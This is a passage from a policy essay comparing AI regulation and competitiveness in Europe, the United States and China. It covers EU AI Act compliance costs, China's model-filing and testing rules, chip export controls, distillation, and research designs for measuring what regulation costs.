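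Chinese chatbots have only 0.03 percent of the European market, according to figures Nagrath cites, so their makers face little exposure to compliance costs there. They also earn almost nothing there. American companies could reduce their exposure to the same level by leaving Europe, but they stay because the market is worth more to them than compliance costs.

The claim that China will catch up as a result is the weakest, because Nagrath does not estimate compliance costs or give an example of a model that an American developer delayed, cancelled or made smaller because of the Act. The high estimate of $24 million per model is a fraction of a percent of a leading developer's budget. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. Compliance costs would have to be many times larger to reduce that revenue advantage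 much.

China's fastest recent gains also came before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, so those duties cannot explain them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites a Stanford report from before that date showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, and that AI leads do not. Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) likewise calls the advantage of being first temporary.

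The United States can keep its lead in AI even though Chinese developers reproduce each American advance within months. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, and that lag persisted for three years while the models themselves changed completely. Claims that the American lead is short-lived are therefore somewhat overstated.

ITIF's argument is also hard to reconcile with the European one. If the Act's costs fall mainly on American companies, they are a poor explanation for why European companies trail American ones. Both claims can be true only if the Act costs American firms more in total but European firms more relative to their revenue, in which case the burden on American firms is less serious.

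### China's filing rules

China's rules of August 2023 cover generative AI offered to the public on the mainland, but not models that a company uses only internally. Before launch, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires staff to check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They must also put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Much of this testing concerns political content, a requirement with no counterpart in European or American safety rules. Bruegel writes that companies must train chatbots only on government-approved information, but the standard is looser than that because it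 allows some unacceptable samples.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what filing costs. If each of the 5,000 checks took five minutes, one round would need about 420 hours, not far from the 343 hours in the 2021 estimate for a high-risk system in Europe. The total would be higher, because developers must also filter the data, repeat failed tests, wait for officials and moderate content after launch. Bruegel adds that the government often issues new decrees, creating the kind of uncertainty that Martens blames in Europe.

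Under these rules, China has stayed within months of the frontier while requiring checks before release, though its developers might be closer without them. The filing rules probably create little competitive gap within China, because they apply to every AI service offered to the public there, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs.

Several other factors also affect Chinese developers, some helping and some hindering them. State support helps. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government-backed investment funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion those firms raised privately from 2013 to 2025. This helps explain how China released 15 times as many notable models as Europe in 2025 with less private investment.

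American export controls on advanced chips hold Chinese AI companies back. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's total computing power. Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. DW (2026) reports that Chinese firms responded by building many open models on "good enough" technology.

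Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably helps Chinese companies too. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of using American models this way, and that analysts saw greater efficiency as another explanation for the narrowing gap. Distillation could bring a follower close to the leader without helping it to overtake. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing pressure from export controls, chips and a crackdown on distillation.

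### Why three economies are too few

Suppose Europe is 10 points behind the United States on some scale, and that it has both stricter rules and less private capital. If r is the harm from strict rules and c the harm from scarce capital, then

r + c = 10

Rules could account for all 10 points, none of them or anything in between. Now add China, which also has strict rules and scarce private capital but is only 3 points behind, thanks to state support worth s:

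r + c − s = 3

Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = 7, but r can still be anything from 0 to 10. Chip controls, distillation, energy prices and the size of the home market would each add another unknown. The comparison shows that strict rules don't always leave a country far behind, but it cannot measure how much they cost.

Comparing American states removes many of these unknowns, because the states share a currency, a capital market, immigration law and access to chips. But the state AI laws mainly bind a few very large developers, who cannot escape New York's law just by moving. A study of where companies locate would therefore probably find no effect, whatever the laws cost. Illinois's audits will allow a better test from 2028, but only if some large developers fall outside the law or products reach Illinois later than other states.

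Comparing sectors within the EU is more promising, because makers of hiring and marketing software may share the same investors, electricity prices and bankruptcy law, while only hiring software makers will have high-risk duties. The staggered start dates also help, since the rules cover hiring and credit software eight months before AI in medical devices. But eight months is a short time, and medical software companies will already be preparing for their own date.

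Researchers could also compare EU countries, because each has its own authorities to enforce the Act. Silicon Continent reports a lawyer's suggestion that some governments might keep their authorities weak on purpose. If they do, researchers could compare companies' sales and launch dates for the same kind of product in a country with strict enforcement and one with almost none.

All these designs would miss any harm that falls on the whole European economy. If American investors avoided every European AI company because they thought Europe was hostile to technology, companies selling marketing software would lose as much investment as those selling hiring software, and comparing the two would show no effect.
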